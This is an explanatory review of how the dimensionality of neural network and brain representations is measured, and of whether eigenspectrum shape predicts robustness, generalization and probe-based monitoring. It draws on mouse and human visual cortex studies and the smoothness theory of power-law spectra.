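# Does the dimensionality of a model's representations predict its robustness, its generalization and how easily it can be monitored?

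## What the dimensionality of a representation is and how it is measured

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before it. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the last layer produces useful output, such as the name of the object in an image or a probability for each word that could come next in a text. For a given input, the activations of each layer form a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

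A layer with 4,096 units represents each input as a list of 4,096 numbers, which is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The points for many inputs usually do not fill that space. If the units rise and fall together, a few directions may account for nearly all the variation between inputs, whereas if the units vary independently, the points spread over many directions. Dimensionality is a count of those directions, and the measures below differ in how they count them. Because it is a property of a set of representations, any figure for "the dimensionality of a model" also depends on which inputs and which layer the researcher chose.

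Neuroscientists have long used such measures on brain recordings. Researchers now apply them to artificial networks to find out whether one number computed from activations can predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Such a number would take little computation and would require no examples of the attack or unfamiliar situation.

There are reasons to expect higher dimensionality to help in some ways and hurt in others. When activations spread over many directions, different properties of the input interfere less with each other, so a later stage can more easily pick out one of them with a weighted sum. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, review this idea for brains and add that spreading information over arbitrarily many directions can harm generalization. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues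 (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, describe a trade-off between robustness, which is better with few dimensions, and ease of readout, which is better with many. Dimensionality could therefore correlate positively with one desirable property and negatively with another.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how neuroscience might help make AI safer, including through work on robustness and assurance. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs, including inputs that an attacker has prepared. Brains are a working example of a robust system, since animals cope well with situations they have never met. Assurance means verifying that a system works as intended, partly by examining its internals, because behavioural checks find only the problems that the checkers thought of. Neuroscientists have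 spent decades trying to describe the internals of large networks that nobody designed to be readable. But Mineault and colleagues caution that much of the neuroscientist's toolkit exists to get round noisy and partial recordings. Researchers with access to every activation of an artificial network mostly do not have that difficulty.

### The behaviour to forecast

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. The attacker typically computes how the model's error responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, and these small changes add up. A model's adversarial robustness is the accuracy it keeps under attacks of a stated size. One explanation for why networks are vulnerable, which Mineault and colleagues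 discuss, is that they rely on features that predict the right answer well on familiar data but fail under small shifts. These fragile features far outnumber the robust ones, and training for accuracy on familiar data does not penalize a network for using them.

Distribution shift can occur without an attacker. In-distribution data resemble the model's training data, and out-of-distribution data differ from them in some way that the researcher should state. Tests of image models commonly use two kinds of shift. In a corruption shift, the classes stay the same but the images are degraded, for example by blur, noise or fog. In a new-class shift, the images show classes that were absent from training. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. For language models, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is less clear because their training text covers so much.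 In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) define it relative to the last stage of training. They count data held out from the fine-tuning set as in-distribution, and a related dataset with a different task, style or complexity as out-of-distribution.

Under a new-class shift, the network has no output unit for the new class, so researchers usually train a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its representations of labelled examples, and train a linear classifier on them. For two classes, the probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the representation $x$ and chooses a class by the score's sign. Only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are new, so the probe's accuracy indicates how well a flat boundary separates the classes in the frozen representation. Researchers also use probes to monitor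 models. A probe on an intermediate layer of a language model can classify content as harmful or harmless, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for AI safety researchers to track dimensionality from layer to layer.

### The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues

Picture a layer with only three units. A thousand images produce a thousand points in ordinary three-dimensional space, and together the points form a cloud, which might be round like a ball or long like a cigar. The covariance matrix summarizes that shape. For $M$ inputs with representations $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

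$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (x_m - \bar{x})(x_m - \bar{x})^{\top},$$

a square table with one row and one column per unit. The entry for two different units is large and positive when they tend to rise together, and the diagonal holds each unit's own variance.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its axis. The eigenspectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. A cigar-shaped cloud with variance 8 along its length and 1 in each of the two directions across it has the eigenspectrum 8, 1, 1.

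The cigar has three dimensions if we measure by rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. But rank is a poor measure in practice, because slight noise or rounding error lifts every eigenvalue above zero, and a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the one with the most. Researchers therefore use measures that account for how much variance each direction has.

### Three measures of the whole cloud

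The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $D$. Adding a very small eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. For the cigar, the ratio is $10^2 / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66$, or about 1.5. Chun and colleagues note that, as a rule of thumb, if the participation ratio is about $n$, the $n$ largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In the cigar, the first eigenvalue alone accounts for 80 per cent.

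Effective rank starts from the share of each direction in the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. It treats the shares as probabilities, takes their entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread), and turns the entropy back into a count by taking the exponential:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If $D$ directions have equal shares, the effective rank is again exactly $D$. The cigar, with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.64 and an effective rank of about 1.9.

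The name RankMe is used for two versions of effective rank that can give different values. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced effective rank to the evaluation of image networks, and its title is now a common name for the measure. It computes the shares from the singular values of the matrix of representations, whereas Li and colleagues compute them from the covariance eigenvalues. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Taking square roots evens out the shares, so the version from singular values is larger whenever the shares are unequal. For the cigar it is about 2.6. A paper that reports an effective rank has to state which version it used, or its figures cannot be compared with those in other papers.

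The spectral exponent, α, describes how fast the eigenspectrum falls. In many networks and brain areas, the $n$-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, which is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot. A larger α means a steeper fall and fewer dominant directions. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) treats α as controlling dimensionality, and *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) states that a higher exponent corresponds to a lower dimensionality. This is easy to get backwards because the other measures rise with dimensionality. Using α also assumes that the eigenspectrum follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that the assumptions behind α fail when representations have collapsed onto a few directions.

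The table gives the two counts for the cigar and for two power-law spectra over 1,000 directions.

| Eigenspectrum | Participation ratio | Effective rank, from eigenvalues | Effective rank, from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Falls as 1/n (α = 1) | 34 | 180 | 790 |
| Falls as 1/n² (α = 2) | 2.5 | 5.1 | 180 |

For the cigar, with eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the choice of measure seems to matter little. With 1,000 directions, it can change the answer by a factor of 20 or more. Fadanni and colleagues describe the participation ratio as typically close to the effective rank. That is true for the cigar, but for the 1/n spectrum the effective rank is five times as large. The participation ratio depends mostly on the large eigenvalues because it squares them, while the hundreds of small eigenvalues in the long tail still add to the entropy used to compute the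 effective rank. The participation ratio can never exceed the effective rank from the same eigenvalues. Even so, switching measures may reverse the ranking of two models if one has more of its variance in the largest eigenvalues and also a longer tail of small ones.

*RankMe* tests whether effective rank can predict a network's performance. Garrido and colleagues studied 110 image networks, trained by five methods on the ImageNet photo collection without labels. They computed effective rank on ImageNet and then measured the accuracy of linear probes, both on ImageNet and on other data, including satellite images and a collection with 8,142 classes of animals and plants. Within one training method, a higher effective rank generally went with higher probe accuracy, on unfamiliar data too. On the satellite images, however, all the models scored so close together that no clear relation appeared.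 On a dataset of car models, one method's best network did not have the highest rank, and the paper concludes that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. The evidence therefore supports using effective rank to choose among networks trained by the same method, but the paper advises against using it to compare networks from different methods, because rank is only one of the things that affect performance.

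### Dimension within a small neighbourhood

The measures so far are called global because they describe the whole cloud. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which points spread within a small neighbourhood. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. The usual estimator therefore uses the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours to estimate $d$.

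Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this fact into a maximum-likelihood estimator, meaning one that picks the $d$ under which the measured distances are most probable. The derivation assumes that the neighbourhood is flat and that points have the same density throughout it. As the radius $r$ around a point grows, new neighbours then appear at random at the rate

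$$\lambda(r) = n f\, d\, V_d\, r^{d-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $f$ the density at the centre and $V_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) lays out the steps that follow. One writes down the probability of the distances under this rate and maximizes it over both $d$ and the unknown density. The density drops out. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, who applied the estimator to image models, write the result as

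$$\hat{m}_K(x) = \left[\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \ln \frac{T_K(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour and $K$ is the number of neighbours in use.

For example, the end point of an evenly spaced row of points has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on. With $K = 5$, the four logarithms average 0.81 and the estimate is 1.23, somewhat above the true dimension of 1. With 20 neighbours, the estimate falls to 1.08. On a surface, the distances grow roughly as the square root of $j$, which halves every logarithm and doubles the estimate.

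To get one figure for a model, researchers average the local estimates across points, using either the arithmetic or the harmonic mean. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that Levina and Bickel used the arithmetic mean, but that the maximum-likelihood estimate for the whole set is the harmonic mean. If two points have local estimates of 2 and 6, the arithmetic mean is 4 and the harmonic mean is 3. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) describes averaging the inverses, which amounts to using the harmonic mean, as a remedy for the estimator's large bias at small $K$. Yu and colleagues used the arithmetic mean.

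### How global and local measures can disagree

Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance along two axes, so their participation ratio and effective rank are both 2. Their local dimension is 1, because from any point the only way to move is along the circle. Jazayeri and Ostojic also use a ring to introduce this distinction, calling the global measure embedding dimension and the local one intrinsic dimension. The two can differ by much more than one. If an angle θ is represented by cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 50θ and sin 50θ, the result is still a closed loop with one degree of freedom, but it has equal variance in 100 directions, so its participation ratio is 100. Jazayeri and Ostojic review a similar case in the brain, where the joint activity of mouse neurons that track head direction lay on a ring so twisted that it took up many more dimensions than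 one.

Clusters can also make the participation ratio and the local dimension differ, even without any curvature. Suppose a layer's representations form 101 tight clusters, all equally far from each other, and the points in each cluster lie along a short line. The whole cloud then has a participation ratio of about 100 but a local dimension of 1, so whether the layer counts as high-dimensional depends on the measure. An image classifier can approach this arrangement because its training rewards it for grouping images of the same class and separating the classes.

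Some authors use "global" differently. Yu and colleagues move from local to global dimension by raising $K$ in the nearest-neighbour formula, and a large-$K$ estimate can differ greatly from a participation ratio. Suppose the points of a cluster lie within 0.01 of each other and the next cluster is a distance of 1 away. If a point's $K$-th neighbour is the first one outside its cluster, every logarithm in the formula is at least 4.6, and the estimate is below 0.22. With 101 such clusters, the participation ratio would still be about 100. When a paper claims that global dimension fails to predict some outcome, it is therefore necessary to check which meaning of "global" it uses.

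### What these measures are not

Hidden width is the number of units in a layer. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the corresponding number for a brain recording its ambient dimensionality, and point out that it does not describe how the activity is organized. Width sets an upper limit on the other measures and can also change their values below that limit. Extending the 1/n spectrum from 1,000 to 10,000 directions raises the participation ratio from 34 to 58, although α is still 1. Li and colleagues likewise note that effective rank changes with width and their exponent does not. Anyone who compares a small model with a large one by effective rank needs to show that width alone does not explain the difference.

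Effective rank can also be computed for a matrix of weights, which stay fixed after training, while a model's representations depend on its inputs. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found little correlation between the effective rank of a language model's last-layer representations and that of its unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last representation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A result about the effective rank of one therefore does not carry over to the other.

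Two other quantities are described in similar terms. The first is the number of directions in which a network's loss curves sharply, which is a different property from the spread of its activations. The second, effective manifold dimension, is computed from activations, but for one class at a time and with extra weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart.

### How inputs, layer and neighbourhood size change the estimate

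Even with the measure fixed, the figure depends on how much data went into it. A cloud of 50 points spans at most 49 directions, whatever the network could do with more. Chun and colleagues derive a simple approximation for the participation ratio. With $P$ inputs, $Q$ units and a true value γ, the ordinary estimate satisfies on average

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{estimate}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

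The formula assumes large numbers and activations of fairly uniform size, but it shows roughly how large the error is. For a layer of 4,096 units with a true participation ratio of 100, the estimate would be about 81 from 483 inputs and about 32 from 48 inputs. A layer of the same size with a true ratio of 1,000 would be estimated at about 45 from 48 inputs, so a tenfold difference between two models would shrink to a factor of 1.4.

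The bias arises because the ordinary calculation includes products in which the same input or the same unit appears twice. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over products whose inputs and units all differ. On artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, their version recovered the right value over a wide range of sample sizes. They also applied it to Llama 3, a language model from Meta with 4,096 units in each layer they read, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, though it kept the general pattern from layer to layer. This gives some support for using the ordinary estimate in studies that hold the inputs and the width constant and only rank models, but less support for comparing numbers across papers.

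For artificial networks, the estimate is usually limited by having too few inputs, and adding more is often easy. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 images gave a highly accurate effective rank. Brain recordings are also limited by how few neurons they sample. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a spectral exponent close to 1 from 166 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, but cautions that this may be too few neurons for the value to converge.

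Measured dimensionality also depends on the layer. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio rises towards the middle layers and then falls, so comparing a middle layer of one model with the last layer of another would confound depth with dimensionality. Language models also produce a representation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must choose which tokens to measure. Li and colleagues use the last token at the last layer, reasoning that it directly determines the prediction of the next token and draws on everything before it. Dimensionality can also be measured at a different layer from the outcome it is used to predict. Garrido and colleagues computed effective rank at the output of a projector, an extra block that exists only during training, and used it to predict how well probes would do on the layer before that block.

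Nearest-neighbour estimates depend on $K$, the number of neighbours used. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the variance of the estimate at a single point as about $d^2/(K-3)$, where $d$ is the true dimension. If the true dimension is 10, the standard deviation is about 2.4 with 20 neighbours and about 1 with 100. But a larger neighbourhood is less likely to be flat or evenly filled, and the resulting error can raise or lower the estimate. Fadanni and colleagues illustrate the effect of curvature with a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Their estimator, which fits the whole curve of how many pairs of points lie within each distance, gave about 2 for neighbourhoods of up to roughly 1,000 points and rose towards 3 for larger ones. In the image models of Yu and colleagues, the estimate fell as $K$ grew. Its correlations with the outcomes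 they studied weakened at large $K$ and in some cases changed sign.

Noise also distorts local estimates, because it scatters points in every direction over the short distances that local estimators use. In a test on artificial data, Chun and colleagues found that a popular estimator based on only the two nearest neighbours gave values that were much too high. High dimension is a problem because the number of points that nearest-neighbour methods need grows exponentially with the dimension. Fadanni and colleagues put the practical limit at a dimension of about 10, above which the methods tend to underestimate it.

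Another experiment by Fadanni and colleagues shows how much estimates can differ for the same network. They trained a network of 256 recurrent units, whose activations feed back into the same layer, to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. The activity should have two dimensions, one for the direction and one for the time since the trial began. A method based on the covariance eigenvalues gave 7, because the activity lay on a surface that was curved and tilted through several directions. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave 3.34, probably because the points were unevenly spread. The two-neighbour estimator gave 7.03, mostly because of noise, and dropped to 2.05 after the researchers thinned out the data. Their own estimator gave 2.35.

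## The mouse visual cortex and the argument that a code must be smooth

The idea that the eigenspectrum affects robustness draws heavily on recordings from awake mice. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and reported the results in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. The mice saw 2,800 photographs, each at least twice. Each photograph produced a list of about 10,000 responses, one per neuron, so the measures used for artificial networks apply here too, with neurons in place of units.

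Neurons in the brain, unlike units in most artificial networks, respond differently to repeated showings of the same picture. This noise spreads the responses over many directions unrelated to the picture. Ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, would count those directions too.

Stringer and colleagues therefore developed cross-validated principal component analysis, or cvPCA. It finds the eigenvectors $u_n$ from the responses to one showing of the images. It then projects the responses from both showings onto each eigenvector, multiplies the two projections for each image, and averages over the $M$ images:

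$$\hat{\lambda}_n = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(u_n \cdot x_m^{(1)}\right)\left(u_n \cdot x_m^{(2)}\right),$$

where $x_m^{(1)}$ and $x_m^{(2)}$ are the responses to the first and second showing of image $m$, with the mean subtracted. The noise in one showing is unrelated to the noise in the other, so its contribution averages out. Suppose that along some direction the image accounts for a variance of 1 and noise for a variance of 4. The ordinary calculation gives 5 from a single showing and 3 from the average of two, while the product of the two showings gives about 1.

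With the noise removed, the $n$-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to $1/n$ from about the tenth eigenvalue on, which is a spectral exponent α of about 1. This pattern persisted after the researchers whitened the images, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels that give photographs their own power-law spectrum. That suggests the neurons did not simply inherit the power law from the photographs. The measured number of dimensions did depend on the size of the image set. According to Fadanni and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, Stringer and colleagues found a linear dimension of about 30 for a set of 32 images and around 1,000 for the 2,800 photographs. The figure of 30 is close to the maximum that 32 images could have shown.

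Stringer and colleagues also showed the mice stimuli that varied in only a few ways. For example, a set of gratings (striped patterns) that differ only in direction is one-dimensional. The eigenspectrum fell more steeply for such sets, as the researchers had predicted from a theorem about smooth codes. The link to robustness comes from the same theorem.

### How smoothness limits the spectrum

In the theory, the eigenvalue spectrum has to balance information against smoothness. A flatter spectrum can carry more information. If all eigenvalues are equal, the neurons are uncorrelated and each one adds something new, whereas if only one eigenvalue is above zero, all the neurons repeat the same signal. But a flatter spectrum also puts more variance into directions where the response changes quickly with the stimulus. With too much of that variance, the response is no longer a smooth function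 of the stimulus.

The case of a single angle θ, such as the orientation of a line, shows where the limit lies. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, write the response as a set of waves. For each frequency $n$ from 1 to $N$, the response has two coordinates,

$$n^{-\alpha/2} \cos n\theta \quad \text{and} \quad n^{-\alpha/2} \sin n\theta,$$

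so the variance at frequency $n$ falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If θ changes by a small amount δ, these two coordinates move by a distance of $n \cdot n^{-\alpha/2}\,\delta$, because a wave of frequency $n$ changes $n$ times as fast as a wave of frequency 1. Adding the squares of these distances over all frequencies gives a total of $S\delta^2$, where

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{2-\alpha}.$$

The table gives this squared sensitivity $S$ for several exponents.

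| Exponent α | 100 frequencies | 1,000 frequencies | 10,000 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,050 | 500,500 | 50,005,000 |

As the number of frequencies grows, the sum approaches a finite value if the exponent is above 3 and increases without limit otherwise. In the second case, the response of infinitely many neurons has no derivative, and its path through activation space is a fractal, jagged at every scale.

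More dimensions relax the requirement. If the stimulus varies in $d$ ways, the number of waves with frequency up to $k$ grows as $k^d$, so the $n$-th wave has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. Its contribution to the squared sensitivity is then about $n^{2/d - \alpha}$, and the sum stays finite only if

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}.$$

The limit is 3 for one-dimensional stimuli, 2 for two dimensions, 1.2 for ten and 1.002 for a thousand, and it approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Photographs vary in a very large number of ways, so the limit for them is probably close to 1. If so, the mouse's exponent of 1 means that its code is about as flat as a smooth code can be. The researchers reported in the abstract of a talk at the ENS in Paris that responses to stimulus sets of different dimensions were also at the limit.

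The match looks looser for gratings, where Harris (2025), a co-author of the mouse study, gives the observed exponent as about 4 and the limit as 3. The observed value comes from later work on tuning curves, which describe how one neuron's response depends on the direction of the grating. According to the poster *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, the standard smooth curves predict a spectrum that falls exponentially, which contradicts the recordings. Harris and colleagues built an AI system to search for a better equation, and it replaced the squared term in the usual bell curve with a power $p$. They then proved that for $p$ below 2 the population has an exponent of $2(p+1)$. Most cells had a $p$ of about 1, which gives a curve with a sharp peak and an exponent of 4. A population can thus satisfy the smoothness condition even though each neuron's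 tuning curve has a kink, provided that the kinks fall at different stimuli.

A steep spectrum also does not guarantee a smooth code, although the theorem shows that every smooth code must have a steep enough spectrum. If every neuron switched from 0 to 1 when a stimulus crossed the same threshold, all the variance would lie in a single direction. The spectrum would then be as steep as possible, but a tiny change in the stimulus near the threshold would switch every neuron.

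### Is the mouse's code at the limit?

The argument that the brain's code is at the limit of smoothness depends on the exponent being very close to 1. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2018) released their data as *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*, so others could check the exponent. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that cvPCA is biased. It removes noise from the size of each eigenvalue but takes the directions from responses that still contain noise. That noise can tilt the directions away from those in which the images cause the most variance, so the method can end up measuring signal along the wrong axes.

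Pospisil and Pillow simulated recordings that matched the mouse data but followed a known power law. cvPCA underestimated the exponent, especially when signal and noise lay along unrelated directions. Their own method makes unbiased estimates of the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares and higher powers, then fits a spectrum to those averages, so it doesn't have to estimate directions.

A power law with a bend fitted all seven recordings better than a single power law. The first ten or so eigenvalues fell with an exponent of about 0.5 and the rest with an exponent of about 1.2, whereas cvPCA had given an average exponent of 1.01. Whether this makes the code higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The participation ratio was 1.68 times that of a 1/n spectrum, because the largest eigenvalues were more nearly equal. But 357 directions accounted for 75 per cent of the variance,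 compared with 902 for the 1/n spectrum. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the representation is substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work implied.

A tail exponent of 1.2 is compatible with smoothness because it is above 1. But it undermines the claim that the code sits exactly at the limit, unless natural images have far fewer dimensions than people assume. With ten dimensions, the limit would be 1.2. Pospisil and Pillow also suggest an explanation that doesn't require smoothness. The most efficient spectrum depends on how noisy the input is. An efficient code flattens the spectrum when the input is clean but averages over noisy input, which makes the spectrum steep.

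### From smoothness to robustness

Stringer and colleagues proved a result about derivatives, but the idea that a code near the limit balances expressiveness against robustness is a conjecture. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* notes this before testing the idea on artificial networks. The reasoning behind the conjecture is that if a tiny change in the image moves the representation a long way, whatever reads the representation is likely to make mistakes.

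That step assumes a lot. A differentiable function can still be extremely steep, and multiplying every response by 1,000 makes the code 1,000 times as sensitive without changing α. Any real network has finitely many units, so if each unit is smooth, the whole code is differentiable whatever the value of α, and the theorem gives only a rough guide to how steep the code might be. The eigenvalues are averages over all stimuli, so they don't show how steep the code is at the particular stimulus where a mistake happens.

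The most doubtful assumption may be that movement of the representation harms the decoder, because two decoders can be affected very differently even when the eigenspectrum is the same. With an exponent of 2 and 1,000 frequencies, the waves are well into the fractal range. A decoder that reads the angle from the two coordinates at frequency 1 is hardly affected by the other 1,998, and its answer changes by one degree when the angle does. A decoder that relies on the coordinates at frequency 1,000 is badly affected by small changes in the angle, because a change of 0.18 degrees takes those coordinates through half a cycle.

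Tatsukawa and Teramae make this objection precise. They add two kinds of random noise to the waves: input noise of strength $\sigma_1$, which changes the stimulus before the neurons respond, and neural noise of strength $\sigma_0$, which changes each neuron's response independently. They then compute the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the best possible decoder could recover the stimulus. Its inverse is the smallest error variance that an unbiased decoder can achieve. For small noise it is

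$$I = \frac{S}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 S},$$

where $S$ is the squared sensitivity from the table. It appears twice because a more sensitive code amplifies the input noise along with the signal.

As $S$ grows, the information approaches $1/\sigma_1^2$. With stimulus noise of 0.01 radians and response noise of 0.01 response units, an exponent of 4 allows a standard error of about 0.0127 radians. An exponent of 3 or below, with infinitely many neurons, allows 0.01 radians, which equals the stimulus noise. So the fractal codes that the conjecture treats as fragile are at least as accurate as the smooth ones.

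The explanation is that flattening the spectrum adds high-frequency activity but leaves the low-frequency activity in place, and a good decoder can concentrate on the low frequencies. Tatsukawa and Teramae checked this with a simulated decoder that picks the most probable stimulus. When they removed the neurons with the highest frequencies first, accuracy barely changed until almost no neurons were left, but it dropped much sooner when they started with the lowest frequencies.

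If flatter codes are no less accurate, something else has to explain why the brain does not use them. Tatsukawa and Teramae propose that the reason is energy use, which they measure as the sum of a code's squared responses. This sum rises as the spectrum gets flatter. When the exponent α is below the limit, flattening the spectrum uses more energy and adds no information, while above the limit, making it steeper loses information. As long as the weight on energy is small, the best exponent is exactly $1 + 2/d$, for any measure of energy use that falls as α rises. The smoothness theory gives the same exponent, so observing it cannot tell us which theory is right. The reanalysis is also a problem for both. Tatsukawa and Teramae report that information still increases as the exponents of the bent power law fall, but if natural images have very many dimensions, their optimum is close to 1 and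 a tail exponent of 1.2 would not match it either.

Their result holds for small noise and for a decoder that knows the code perfectly. They also assume that neurons respond in simple waves, which is only approximately true of real neurons in the visual cortex. Under these conditions, a code flatter than the limit need not lose information about the stimulus, which removes one argument for the robustness reading. Such a code may still be risky for a decoder that has learned to use the wrong directions. This weaker claim is the relevant one for artificial networks, because training is not guaranteed to produce the best possible decoder.

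### Random noise and an adversary

Noise in neurons and an adversary's perturbation are different problems, and success against one is little evidence of success against the other. Neural noise enters after the stimulus, and more neurons can help to average it out. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, studied the limits of this averaging in the mouse visual cortex, using recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The mice saw gratings angled between 43 and 47 degrees, and the researchers estimated how well a linear decoder could distinguish small differences in angle. Neurons share some of their noise, which could limit accuracy no matter how many neurons are added. The researchers extrapolated from the eigenspectrum of the noise, which is separate from the image-driven spectrum that Stringer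 and colleagues measured, and found no such limit. In one mouse, the information would grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons would carry about twice as much.

An adversarial perturbation changes the image itself, so every neuron responds to the same altered image and adding neurons does not average the change away. The perturbation resembles Tatsukawa and Teramae's input noise more than their neural noise, but their input noise is random, whereas an adversary chooses the direction of the change. If a decoder is roughly linear over such small changes, a random perturbation typically moves its output much less than the worst perturbation of the same length. The ratio is about one over the square root of the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the ratio is about 1/390. A model that does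 well under random noise could therefore still fail completely under attack.

When the stimulus is a single angle, it can change along only one dimension, so this difference disappears. Tatsukawa and Teramae extend their formula to stimuli of many dimensions, but they still assume that the noise in each dimension is independent. Their analysis therefore cannot show that a flat spectrum is safe against an adversary, nor can the smoothness theorem show that a steep one is.

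### The same pattern in people

Human vision is a natural comparison because it copes well with unfamiliar conditions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed brain scans of eight people who had each seen up to about 10,000 photographs. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each measurement covers a cube of tissue 1.8 millimetres across, so it combines the activity of a great many neurons.

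Their method is stricter than cvPCA because a direction counts only if it carries signal for new images as well as repeated ones. They found the directions using seven eighths of the photographs, then measured the covariance between responses to two showings of the remaining eighth. They also averaged neighbouring eigenvalues in groups, which can reveal a signal in the tail that is too weak to detect in any single direction.

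The spectrum followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, from the first direction to several thousand, in all eight people. The exponent was about 1.6, but Gauthaman and colleagues warn against comparing it with the mouse value, because ordinary principal component analysis, cvPCA and their own method give different slopes on the same scans. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, uses a single method for mice and humans and reports power laws over more than 1,000 dimensions in both. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar pattern in macaques, from far fewer neurons.

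The human study also shows that people share many of these directions. Two people could have identical eigenspectra and still represent images in unrelated ways, so Gauthaman and colleagues rotated one person's responses to line up with another's and tested the match on held-out images from a set of 766 that everyone had seen. The shared signal extended over slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Matching the brains by anatomy alone revealed only about ten shared directions. This is evidence that much of the tail carries real information about images. The robustness argument depends on this because the smoothness limit is a condition on the tail.

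Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimensionality of the visual cortex is ill-defined, because any estimate depends mostly on how many images and recording sites the researchers had. That is fair for counts that include the tail of weak directions, but not for the participation ratio. An exact power law with an exponent of 1.6 would have a participation ratio of about 4.5 over 10,000 directions, and adding more directions would hardly change it. The ratio is stable here because the thousands of weak directions that the study was designed to detect contribute almost nothing to it.

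The study did not test how well participants recognized altered images, so it does not tie the spectrum to robustness in people. The spectrum may also not be specific to vision. In a region at the front of the brain that responds only weakly to images, the signal was about ten times smaller but fell off in a similar way. Gauthaman and colleagues mention that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, could produce such spectra without any pressure towards robustness. Theoretical work suggests that this kind of learning can leave a few connections much stronger than the rest, which under certain conditions leads to a power-law spectrum.

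## Giving artificial networks a brain-like spectrum

Recordings alone cannot show whether a 1/n spectrum makes vision robust, because nobody can change the eigenspectrum of a mouse's visual cortex and then test the animal. Researchers can change the eigenspectrum of an artificial network by adding a training penalty that grows as the spectrum departs from a chosen shape.

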